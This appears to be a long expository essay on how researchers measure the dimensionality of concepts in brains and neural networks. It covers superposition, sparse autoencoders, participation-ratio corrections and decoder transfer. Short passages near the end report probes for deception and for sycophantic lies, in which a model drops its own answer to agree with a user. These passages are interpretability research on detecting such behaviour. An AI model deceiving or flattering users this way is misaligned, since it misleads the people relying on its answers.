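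The mouse's choice is less confounded than its reward. Angelaki and colleagues measured choice-related activity in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel first moved, so it could not have been a response to the feel of the wheel or the movement of the patch. General arousal cannot explain it either, because the comparison is between left and right turns, and a mouse should be about equally aroused before both. Single-neuron tests that controlled for the stimulus still found correlates of choice in 120 of 201 regions. The International Brain Laboratory says in *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) that this shows decision-making is distributed across many regions. The map supports a weaker claim because, as Angelaki and colleagues note, they cannot determine from their data whether the different brain systems make specific contributions to the decision.

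### Two averages always lie on a line

The response to feedback may have many dimensions, as the objection says, but the evidence for this is the shape of the activity over time, such as the licking rhythm and the two peaks in the inferior colliculus. The number of responding regions doesn't support the claim, because the map would have just as many coloured regions without those features.

A map that compares two averages cannot reveal more than one dimension. Let $d_i$ be the difference between unit $i$'s average activity on rewarded and unrewarded trials. If both outcomes are equally common, the covariance between units $i$ and $j$ across the two averages is

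$$C_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{4}\,d_i d_j$$

This matrix has only one eigenvalue above zero, because two points always lie on a line. Reward thus provides a real example of wide spread with one dimension, but only because the comparison leaves no room for a second. The result would be the same if reward triggered fifty separate processes. (The experiments on object categories could reveal more dimensions because they compared eight average patterns.)

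### Value without a value module

An artificial network does not lick or become aroused, so it can show whether value spreads widely without licking or arousal. Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018), in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles of Distributed Economic Choice*, trained small networks to choose between two gambles. Each network received four numbers, the reward size and probability for the left and right gambles. These passed through three layers of 20 units to one output unit per gamble, and the network chose the gamble with the higher output. Training adjusted the connections to bring the chosen output closer to the reward that followed. After 3,000 trials, the networks picked the better gamble about 85% of the time, close to monkeys' performance.

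In modular theories of choice, one part of the brain calculates the value of each option, another compares the values and a third selects an action. The network had no such parts built in, and training did not produce them. In every layer, the activity of more than 80% of units correlated with the size of a reward, and similar shares correlated with its probability, its position and the final choice.

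This is partly because each unit adds up signals from the whole layer before it, so few units are likely to be unrelated to the inputs. The test for a correlate was also lenient, since with the 1,000 trials analyzed, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough to reach $p < 0.05$.

No unit represented only value. Units responded differently to gambles with the same expected value, such as a reward of 0.4 with a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 1.6 with a probability of 0.1 (both 0.16). Silencing random units made the choices worse, especially the difficult ones, but even silencing a quarter of a layer was usually not catastrophic.

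Although the share of responding units was high in every layer, the way they responded changed. Units that rose with the value of the left gamble tended to fall with the value of the right one. The correlation between the two sensitivities was −0.58 in the first layer and −0.93 in the third, so by the third layer most units were close to tracking the difference in value. A rough calculation shows how this affects dimensionality. Suppose the two values vary independently, units are equally sensitive to both on the whole, and the sensitivities to each value average zero across units. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the sensitivities, the part of the activity that depends on the two values has a dimensionality of

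$$D=\frac{2}{1+\rho^2}$$

This gives about 1.5 in the first layer and 1.07 in the third. A count of responding units would miss the change.

Balasubramani and colleagues do not present the network as a realistic model of the brain. It performs only one task, and they acknowledge that a network that performs many tasks might develop more specialized parts. Their results show that widespread value signals can arise without a central source broadcasting them, but they do not show that the brain's signals arise this way.

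### One broadcast or many local effects?

In some of the mouse data, after the first responses in auditory and brainstem areas, activity in the other regions began to differ between rewards and errors at roughly similar times. This timing does suggest a common signal broadcast across the brain, as Angelaki and colleagues argue. But licking could also explain it, since licking begins at a particular moment and its effects could reach many regions together.

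Even a broadcast signal could have several dimensions. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues note that dopamine neurons also respond when an animal mispredicts sensory information unrelated to value. They suggest that the dopamine system may signal errors along many dimensions instead of a single scale from worse to better than expected.

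Spread alone does not show whether an event broadcasts one signal across the brain or has many separate local consequences. Suppose a drop of water raises activity by 3 units in region A, 2 in region B and 1 in region C. This pattern could arise because all three regions receive the same reward signal at different strengths, or because A responds to the click of the valve, B to the taste and C to the licking.

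Playing the click without giving any water could distinguish the two explanations. If the regions share one signal, their responses should keep the ratio 3:2:1, whatever the click is worth to the mouse. If they respond to different things, the responses should be 3, 0 and 0, which is not a scaled copy of the first pattern and so requires a second dimension.

Angelaki and colleagues propose two experiments. One would stimulate the dopamine system directly with light, which could reinforce behaviour without licking. The other would compare the same licking movements in thirsty mice and mice that have drunk their fill. Regions that track licking should respond equally in both groups, while regions that track the value of the water should respond less in the mice that are full.

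## Superposition, or how networks store one feature across many neurons

Balasubramani and colleagues' gambling networks had more than enough neurons for their inputs, so their widespread value signals were not due to a lack of space. In a language model, by contrast, a layer may have a few thousand neurons, but a text can have any number of properties, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers call a property that a network represents a feature, and usually model it as a direction in activation space. A network with more features than neurons can store them in superposition, with overlapping directions, so even a simple feature may involve many neurons.

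### Why rare features can share units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how this can happen. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ invented features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the features into a smaller number of units, $m$, and its transpose $W^\top$ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) expands them again:

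$$h=Wx\qquad\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction in the space of $m$ units. To estimate a feature, the network computes how far $h$ lies along that feature's direction and adds a constant bias from $b$. The ReLU function then replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring $x'$ as close as possible to $x$, and gives more weight to errors on important features.

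The result depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two units and five features of differing importance:

| How often each feature is zero | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, in two pairs that point in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

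Without the ReLU, rarity makes no difference, and the network keeps only as many features as it has units.

Two features can share a unit with little error if both are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider the smallest case, in which two features that are each either 0 or 1 share a single unit, with $h=x_1-x_2$. A positive value means the first feature is present, a negative value means the second is, and zero means neither is. The network makes an error only when both are present, because they cancel out and it misses both. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, this happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the unit represented only the first feature and the network always treated the second as absent, the error would be $p$. For features present 5% of the time,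 sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

Without the cutoff at zero, a probe that estimates a feature's value as a weighted sum can explain at most half the variance of either feature here, however rare the features are. A low score from such a probe therefore doesn't show that the feature is absent.

### Five features in two dimensions

In an ideal pentagon, the five directions have length 1 and neighbours are 72° apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. The network then reads:

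| Feature | Reading along its direction | After ReLU | After ReLU with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

The non-zero readings for absent features are called interference. ReLU alone removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the two positive ones. The bias also reduces the reading for feature 1, but the network can compensate by lengthening the directions. Making them 20% longer, with a bias of −0.45, would restore the output to 1. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks used both negative biases and longer directions.

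If two neighbours are present, such as features 1 and 2, the same bias of −0.31 also gives the right answer. But if features 1 and 3 are present, the value for each is only 0.19, while the value for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the network outputs zero for both features that are present and a positive value for feature 2, which is absent. Two or more features occur together in 81% of inputs if each is present half the time, but in only 8% if each is present 10% of the time.

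Elhage and colleagues also calculate what share of a dimension each feature gets. If every feature's direction has length 1, a feature's share is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. In the pentagon, each share is $1/(1+2\times0.31^2+2\times0.81^2)$, or two fifths, so the five shares add up to the two available dimensions.

We can therefore infer even less about a concept from a small spread than the ceiling on dimensionality implied. If the five features vary independently and equally, the two units have equal variance and zero covariance, so spread and dimensionality (as measured by the participation ratio) are both 2. The ceiling holds, but we can't tell from either number that the network is storing five features.

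### What determines which neurons a feature uses

If feature 1 lies along the first unit's axis, the first unit responds to all five features and the second responds to four. If we turn the pentagon by a few degrees, both units respond to all five. A researcher mapping feature 3 would find it in every unit of the layer, even though the feature is one number along one direction.

In superposition, a single neuron responds to several features. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they exist in brains as well. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) mentions the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's sitcom co-star.

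Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating the axes can also make each unit respond to several features, even if the features' directions are all at right angles to each other.

Which neurons a feature uses can also depend on other features. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the directions of the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped storing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs instead of a pentagon. Their new directions gave them new weights on each unit, although only the fifth feature's frequency had been altered.

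Correlations between features also affect their arrangement. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles, or side by side if there was too little room. A feature's spread over neurons therefore partly reflects how crowded the layer is and the training data. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks, and they suspect that some of the neat geometry occurs only in the toy model.

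### How much can a layer hold?

Two branches of mathematics help answer this question. Frame theory studies sets of vectors that span a space and can outnumber its dimensions. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than the list has entries.

Frame theory sets a minimum on interference. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$. For five directions in a plane, the minimum is 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it exactly. The largest overlap between any two directions also has a minimum:

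$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j|\;\geq\;\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

A set of directions reaches this second minimum only if all pairs overlap by the same amount and the set covers every direction of the space evenly. Three directions 120° apart in a plane reach it. The pentagon doesn't, because its pairs overlap by two different amounts.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use this theory to work out when the toy model can identify which features are present. They let each feature be only 0 or 1. One of their examples stores 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every pair overlapping by either 1/7 or -1/7. If three features are present, the reading for an absent feature is at most 3/7. The reading for a present feature is at least 5/7, because the other two can each lower it by at most 1/7, so a cutoff between 3/7 and 5/7 always separates present features from absent ones. If four are present, both readings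 can be 4/7, so no cutoff is guaranteed to work.

That is the worst case, and most sets of features interfere less because their positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' illustration, one particular set of six features can be identified correctly from the same 25 dimensions. More generally, they find that a good arrangement of $n$ features in $m$ units can handle about $\sqrt{m}$ active features at once in the worst case and about $m/\log n$ when the active features are random, ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 units and a million features, that is about 100 and 700.

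The total number of features thus matters much less than how many are present at once. A small group of units could represent a very large number of rare features, so finding a concept's correlates only in such a group is weak evidence that the concept has few features.

Researchers may be able to count dimensions despite superposition by studying one family of related inputs at a time. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten units on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always occurred together. The network gave the features within each set directions that were nearly at right angles. If real networks do the same, features in the same family would interfere little with each other.

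### Why features stay readable in later layers

Spread over layers has a different cause, which is that every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and layer 3 adds a quantity $q$ to the stream along a direction $w$ of length 1. If the input and the other layers contribute nothing along $w$, reading the stream along $w$ gives $q$ at every layer from 3 to 32. Probes would succeed at 30 layers, although only one layer wrote $q$. In a real model, later layers add interference along $w$ and may even erase $q$. But researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, which can adjust to some of this interference.

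Information can remain readable in a network after it has largely stopped affecting the answer. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues gave two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral, the activity at the word "Monday" still showed which day it was at layer 30. But around layers 15 to 17, the models copied the day to the end of the prompt, where they produced the answer. After that, changing the day at the original word had much less effect on the answer. Counting every layer where the day was readable at that word would therefore include many where it was no longer important for the answer.

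### Why counting features does not count dimensions

According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy models showed that superposition definitely occurs in some networks. Together with the difficulty of interpreting polysemantic neurons, this led researchers to try to undo superposition in real language models. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which works like the toy model in reverse. It expands a layer's activity $h$ into a much longer list $z$, most of which is zero for any one input, and then tries to rebuild $h$:

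$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Eh)\qquad\qquad \hat h=Dz$$

Training adjusts $E$ and $D$ to make $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few entries of $z$ active. Each column of $D$ is a direction that researchers call a feature, and the full set of features is the autoencoder's dictionary.

These features can be useful. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that made a model keep bringing up the bridge when researchers strengthened it. But the number of features related to a concept does not reliably show how many dimensions the concept has, because that number depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

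*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a small dictionary in which a single feature responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three such features, for letters, digits and encoded characters in base64. This is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the larger dictionary's features represented new concepts. The rest were sparser versions of concepts already in the smaller dictionary.

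The preference for few active features helps explain why splitting happens. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for punctuation in general and others that specify the mark. A question mark then activates two features. If it instead has a separate, complete feature for each mark, a question mark activates only one, so the penalty is lower. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this kind of method inevitably splits hierarchies, which makes the splitting partly a result of the method's assumptions rather than a fact about the network.

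The number of features can be much larger than the number of dimensions. A circle, for example, lies in two linear dimensions. Suppose an autoencoder can use only one feature at a time to reconstruct a point on the circle. With seven evenly spaced features, the worst error is 43% of the radius, and with 36 it falls to 9%. Adding more features always reduces the error, so a single circle could take up every spare feature in the dictionary.

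In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real model. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries 8 or 16 times as large as the layer. They studied concepts such as years, temperatures and colours, which the model represents along curves and curved surfaces. The autoencoders spread each shape over many more features than it has linear dimensions, although one feature per dimension could in principle have been enough. Several of these features responded to overlapping parts of the shape. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

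A count of features can also be too low. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a feature for Einstein that breaks down into several simpler ones. The autoencoder may also have learned little about the network. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

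Bhalla and colleagues suggest interpreting groups of features instead of single ones. They grouped features that tended to be active together or to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each was active. These groups matched the temperature and colour shapes well, but groups based on the similarity of the features' directions did not. They consider the method a workaround because features that respond to more than one concept make the groups unreliable.

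### A circle that no single direction captures

Some features take more than one number to describe, so they can't be single directions. The strongest example is the circle of the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse-autoencoder features with similar directions.

Projecting a circle onto a line always loses some of the circle's structure. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle and Monday lands at one end of the line, Tuesday and Sunday land on the same point, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Tilting the line slightly gives each day its own value, but moving to the next day still raises the value for part of the week and lowers it for the rest, so adding a fixed amount would not give the next day.

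A representation with two dimensions could still be two simpler features that researchers have grouped together. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues define when a feature is reducible. They rotate and shift its axes and split the result into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if any such split makes the parts statistically independent, so that

$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$$

or divides the feature into pieces that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example of the first case, and breeds of dog an example of the second. A circle fails both tests. If its radius is 1 and the horizontal position is 0.5, the vertical position must be 0.87 or −0.87, so the two are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't help. Nor does the circle break up into simpler pieces that lie along lines.

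Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close the data come. For independence, they try every rotation and find the one at which one coordinate gives the least information about the other. For the second case, they look for the narrow straight band that contains the largest share of the points. When they ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by a combination of the two measures, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They found few other examples they could interpret, and they don't know why. The definition is purely statistical, so it cannot show whether a model uses a feature.

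To find out, they changed the day within the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the activity at that word with its average. In early layers, this affected the model's answers almost as much as replacing all the activity at that word with activity from a prompt about the new day. But a circle is not enough to do the calculation. GPT-2 also has one but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as random guessing would, while Mistral answered 31 correctly.

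The circle also shows why it is difficult to compare codes across layers. A probe for the circle trained at Mistral's layer 8 had almost no effect on the answer when the researchers used it to change the day at layer 6. A second probe, trained within the plane they had found with the sparse autoencoder at layer 8, worked well at both layers. Two layers may therefore still share a code even if a probe doesn't transfer between them.

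### Are features directions?

Engels and colleagues keep the usual view that a network's activity is a sum of many features, few of which are present at once, but they allow a feature to occupy a plane or a larger space.

Researchers disagree about what the circle represents. Gupta and colleagues concluded that it behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous scale. They found the time of day almost entirely along a separate direction, at 88° to the plane of the circle. Moving the activity around the circle, halfway towards the next day, changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance out of the plane, in the direction that separates early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

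Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, report that the model's output changes smoothly as they move its activity from one day to another. Gupta and colleagues found that intervening in a late layer, close to the output, can produce such smooth changes, whereas their own result came from intervening at layer 2. They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate.

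The plane of the circle seems to hold more than the day. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, Gupta and colleagues found that the activity moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. The angle therefore gives the day, and the distance from the centre partly reflects how definite it is. In ordinary web text, the words before a day also shifted the whole circle. Removing this shared shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. A researcher who ignored the context could mistake some of the context's dimensions for dimensions of the weekday.

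McCoy and colleagues raise a different objection. If a sentence's representation were just the sum of a direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Separate directions for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would then need to learn a direction for every combination of word and position.

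They propose that networks combine each word with its role by a fixed rule. If $f_i$ is the vector for a word (or other element) and $r_i$ is the vector for its role, the representation is approximately

$$W\left(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\right)+b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the tensor product, a table of every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. $W$ and $b$ turn the sum of these tables into an ordinary activation vector. McCoy and colleagues found this kind of structure in seven language models. In GPT-OSS, the one they studied most closely, replacing the model's representations with ones from this formula left its behaviour largely unchanged. The formula also gave good approximations for new combinations, such as sentences with "scientist" as the subject when they had fitted it without any such sentences. This favours a general rule over a separate direction for every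 combination.

Their formula gives another reason why a concept might seem to have more dimensions than it does. The product $f\otimes r$ points in a different direction for each role. If three roles have independent vectors, and $W$ keeps the products independent, the word "cats" can occupy three linear dimensions even if its meaning stays the same. An experiment that always made "cats" the subject would find only one of the three.

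## Measuring dimensionality directly

Researchers can learn far more about a concept's dimensionality from several kinds of direct measurement than from a map of correlates. They can count the dimensions of the activity, test whether a decoder trained on one kind of instance works on another, disrupt one component to see whether others survive, or count the directions they need to control a behaviour. Any measurement can still miss some dimensions, as the experiment with "cats" would, because researchers can present only some of the instances of a concept.

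### Too few samples, too much noise

Suppose a researcher records how $Q$ neurons respond to $P$ stimuli and computes the participation ratio of the eigenvalues. Chun and colleagues show that the result, $D_{\text{naive}}$, is usually too low. If $D$ is the value for unlimited stimuli and neurons, then

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{D}$$

This holds when all three numbers are large and the responses have a similar overall size across neurons and across stimuli. With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true dimensionality of 50, the researcher would measure about 29. If the true dimensionality were 1,000, the measurement would be only 63, and it could not exceed 67 however high the true dimensionality was.

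Chance correlations cause much of this bias. A hundred neurons that vary equally and independently have a dimensionality of 100. But over only 50 stimuli, two unrelated neurons will almost always seem slightly correlated. Positive and negative correlations don't cancel out, because the participation ratio depends on their squares, which average about 0.02. Among 100 neurons, that is enough to reduce the participation ratio to 33.

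A simpler case shows how to correct the bias. Suppose we want to estimate the square of a quantity whose true value is 0, but each measurement gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. If we average two measurements and square the result, we get 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so our estimate averages 0.5. If we instead multiply the two measurements together, we get +1 and −1 equally often, so our estimate averages 0, which is correct.

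Chun and colleagues apply the same idea to the participation ratio, whose numerator and denominator are both averages of products of responses. The researchers leave out any product that repeats a stimulus or neuron where it should use two different ones, so that chance fluctuations aren't multiplied by themselves. This makes the numerator and denominator correct on average, but their ratio still has a small bias.

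Noise usually has the opposite effect, because it adds variance in every direction. One quantity written equally into 100 units has a participation ratio of 1. If each unit also has independent noise, the ratio rises to 3.9 when the noise variance equals the signal variance, and to 14 when it is three times as large. To correct for this, Chun and colleagues present each stimulus twice. Wherever the formula multiplies two responses of the same neuron, they take one response from each presentation, so independent noise cancels on average. Noise that persists across both presentations, such as a slow drift in the recording, does not cancel.

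In simulated data with 50 dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, macaques and people, the uncorrected ratio changed when the researchers left out stimuli or neurons, but the corrected estimate hardly changed. This stability is encouraging, but it can't prove that the estimate is right, because nobody knows the true dimensionality of those recordings.

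Researchers can record every unit in a language model, so only the inputs are limited. Chun and colleagues used 483 sentences in each of nine languages to study Llama 3, which has 4,096 units per layer. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low at each layer. It still showed that dimensionality rises towards the middle layers and then falls, but not the finer differences between layers.

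The correction doesn't change what the participation ratio measures, so activity that traces a circle still has a dimensionality of 2. For such cases, Chun and colleagues also offer a local version that uses only the points close to a given point. A short enough piece of a circle is almost straight, so the local estimate approaches 1. In simulations with noise, the local estimates were close to the true number of underlying variables, while TwoNN, a popular method based on distances between nearest neighbours, gave estimates that were much too high.

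### Counting dimensions in brain scans

Ahlheim and Love (2018), in *Estimating the functional dimensionality of neural representations*, use prediction to separate signal from noise in fMRI. A component that reflects a real signal should help predict the next scanning run, while one that only fits noise should make the prediction worse.

They average the voxel patterns from some of the runs and break the result into components, ordered by how much of the pattern each one accounts for. They then rebuild the pattern from the first component alone, from the first two, and so on, and correlate each version with a held-out run. Their estimate of the dimensionality is the number of components that gives the highest correlation. They use a further run to test whether the region carries any reliable signal.

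Ahlheim and Love tried the method on simulated scans with 4, 8 or 12 true dimensions. With little noise, the estimates were close to the true values. As noise increased, they drifted towards 8, whatever the true value was, because 8 is the middle of the range that the method allowed with 16 stimuli (1 to 15). An estimate of about 8 from very noisy data would therefore be weak evidence about the brain.

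The method subtracts each voxel's average, so the upper end of the range is always one less than the number of conditions. A study that compares faces, houses and tools can't find more than two dimensions in the fusiform face area. The reward experiments compare only wins and losses, so they can't find more than one.

The estimate also depends on what people are doing. Ahlheim and Love reanalysed scans of 22 people who had learned to sort pictures of bugs that differed in their mouths, antennae and legs. One sorting rule used a single feature. The other was an "exclusive or" rule, in which a bug belongs to a category if it has one of two features but not both. In the lateral occipital complex, the estimates for the single-feature rule were 2.9 dimensions in the left hemisphere and 2.7 in the right. For the "exclusive or" rule, the estimate was 4.7 in both.

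The pictures were the same under both rules, so differences between pictures can't explain the increase. But the estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals on the left of 1.3 to 4.3 and 3.2 to 6.5. They also don't match the number of relevant features, which isn't surprising, since the brain may still represent features that don't matter for the task. An "exclusive or" rule can also require an extra dimension for the combination of features, because no weighted sum of the two features alone can separate the categories.

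Diedrichsen, Wiestler and Ejaz (2013), in *A multivariate method to determine the dimensionality of neural representation*, studied activity in the motor cortex using classifiers restricted to its few most important dimensions. In one experiment, people pressed with all the fingers of a hand at different levels of force, and in the other, they pressed with one finger at a time at a fixed force. Ahlheim and Love report that the patterns for force had few dimensions, while those for the fingers had several. The number of dimensions "pressing" has in the motor cortex therefore depends on which presses are included.

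### When a decoder transfers

A count of dimensions doesn't show whether two kinds of instance share any of them. Researchers can check this by training a decoder on one kind and testing it on the other. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews this method for brain imaging. If a decoder trained to tell true statements from false ones in geography also works in biology, the two fields probably share a component of the code.

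Let $d_A$ be the difference between the average patterns for true and false statements in subject A, and $d_B$ the same difference in subject B. If we measure the strength of each code by its squared length, $I_A=d_A\cdot d_A$ and $I_B=d_B\cdot d_B$, then the transfer between them is

$$d_A\cdot d_B=\sqrt{I_A I_B}\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two differences. A transfer of 1 could come from two weak codes ($I_A=I_B=1$) along the same direction, or from two codes twice as strong that are 60° apart. The raw result can't distinguish these cases. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, therefore recommend comparing the transfer with $\sqrt{I_A I_B}$, the value we would expect if both codes used the same direction. If the transfer is reliably lower, the codes differ. If it isn't, they may still differ by too little to detect.

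Transfer can also succeed when the codes have nothing in common. If a single sensor measured the activity of the whole brain, a brighter light and a louder sound might both raise its reading. A decoder trained on brightness would then appear to work for loudness, even if the two activated different neurons. Using more sensors reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Sandhaeger and Siegel simulated magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, with two codes 50 mm apart that shared no neurons. With 19 participants and a realistic signal, transfer was significant in 70% of the simulated experiments. The setup favoured false transfer, because they had placed the codes identically in every participant and made them raise activity in the same direction. The transfer was also far weaker than identical codes would have produced, so the comparison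 they recommend would have revealed most of these errors.

Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, demonstrated the problem in real brains. They scanned the primary visual cortex of five people looking at striped patches. A classifier trained to distinguish two patch positions at one stripe orientation remained extremely accurate at other orientations. Most neurons in this area respond to particular orientations, so largely different neurons signal the position of vertical and horizontal stripes. But each voxel pools them all, which hides the difference. Researchers following the usual reasoning would mistakenly conclude from the classifier's accuracy that the code for position is the same at every orientation.

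In a second test, Soto and Narasiwodeyar compared how far the classifier's scores fell from its decision boundary at each orientation, rather than counting correct answers. The scores changed with orientation in all five people. The researchers recommend running both kinds of test and inferring a shared code only when the classifier transfers and its scores show no detectable change. In this case the combined result was inconclusive.

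Language models don't pose the problem of pooled neurons, but a decoder can still transfer for a reason unrelated to the concept. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe for deception in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The score was the probability that the probe would rank a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 1.000 for all six combinations of different training and test topics. But the deceptive examples followed the same template in every topic, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template rather than deception.

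### Why failed transfer proves little

A decoder's failure on a new kind of instance doesn't establish that the two kinds have separate codes, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any of these worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly on a set in which the user had asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

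Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on every kind of truth at once, and it performed well on all of them. A shared direction existed, but training probes on only one kind of truth had not revealed it.

Suppose, for example, that true statements raise activity by 1 along a direction $g$ in two subjects, A and B. Along a second direction, $s$, at right angles to $g$, they raise activity by 3 in A and lower it by 3 in B. If the noise is equal in all directions, a probe trained on A will weight $g$ and $s$ in the ratio 1 to 3. In B, it will then give true statements a score of $1\times1+3\times(-3)=-8$ relative to false ones, and so get most of them wrong. A probe trained on both subjects would put weight only on $g$, which works for both.

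Scores below chance can be evidence of a shared direction. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, a classifier learned to tell from brain activity whether a person's own position on a screen was on the left or the right. It scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen to chase, and 0.32 for the prey they had not chosen. Reversing the second set of answers would raise the score to 0.68. Separate codes would give scores near chance, 0.5, so the code for the unchosen prey seems to use part of the same axis in the opposite direction.

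The probe that works for every kind of truth doesn't show that truth has only one dimension. Ying and colleagues removed the activity along its direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions they found, all at right angles to each other, gave high accuracy for every kind of truth.

That doesn't prove there are five dimensions either. For any one kind of statement, the difference between the true and false averages lies along a single line. The best probe direction doesn't have to follow that line, because it also avoids noisy directions. Removing the probe's direction can leave part of the original difference behind, which the next probe can find.

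### Disrupting one component and sparing another

A dissociation is an intervention or injury that affects one ability and leaves another intact. On its own, it is weak evidence for two components. Suppose recognizing faces and recognizing objects depend on the same quantity, but faces require at least 0.7 of it and objects only 0.4. An injury that reduces the quantity to 0.5 will impair face recognition but not object recognition.

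In this example, no injury could impair object recognition and spare face recognition. Finding some people with that pattern and others with the reverse, called a double dissociation, would therefore rule the example out. The people with face blindness who learned to recognize greebles and C.K., who had the opposite difficulty, together come close to one.

The argument assumes that both abilities improve as the shared quantity increases. Without that assumption, a single dimension can produce a double dissociation. For example, cooling an aquarium harms the tropical fish but not the trout, and warming it harms the trout but not the tropical fish, yet temperature alone explains both results. A double dissociation also doesn't show that the components are in different places, since two directions in activation space can involve all the same neurons.

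In a language model, researchers can erase a direction without damaging any particular unit. Ying and colleagues removed the activity that linearly predicted one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the activity that remained. Probes for the erased kind performed at chance, while probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on the kind they were trained on. The same happened in reverse when they erased one of those other kinds instead.

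If two kinds of truth used exactly the same direction, erasing one would have erased the other. The code for truth must therefore have at least two linear dimensions. The angle between the directions is harder to determine. If they were only 10° apart, erasing one would leave about a sixth of the other's signal, which a probe might still detect when there is little noise.

Some probes trained after an erasure also worked on certain other kinds of truth but failed on the rest. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions are general, some are specific to one kind of truth, and some are shared by a few kinds.

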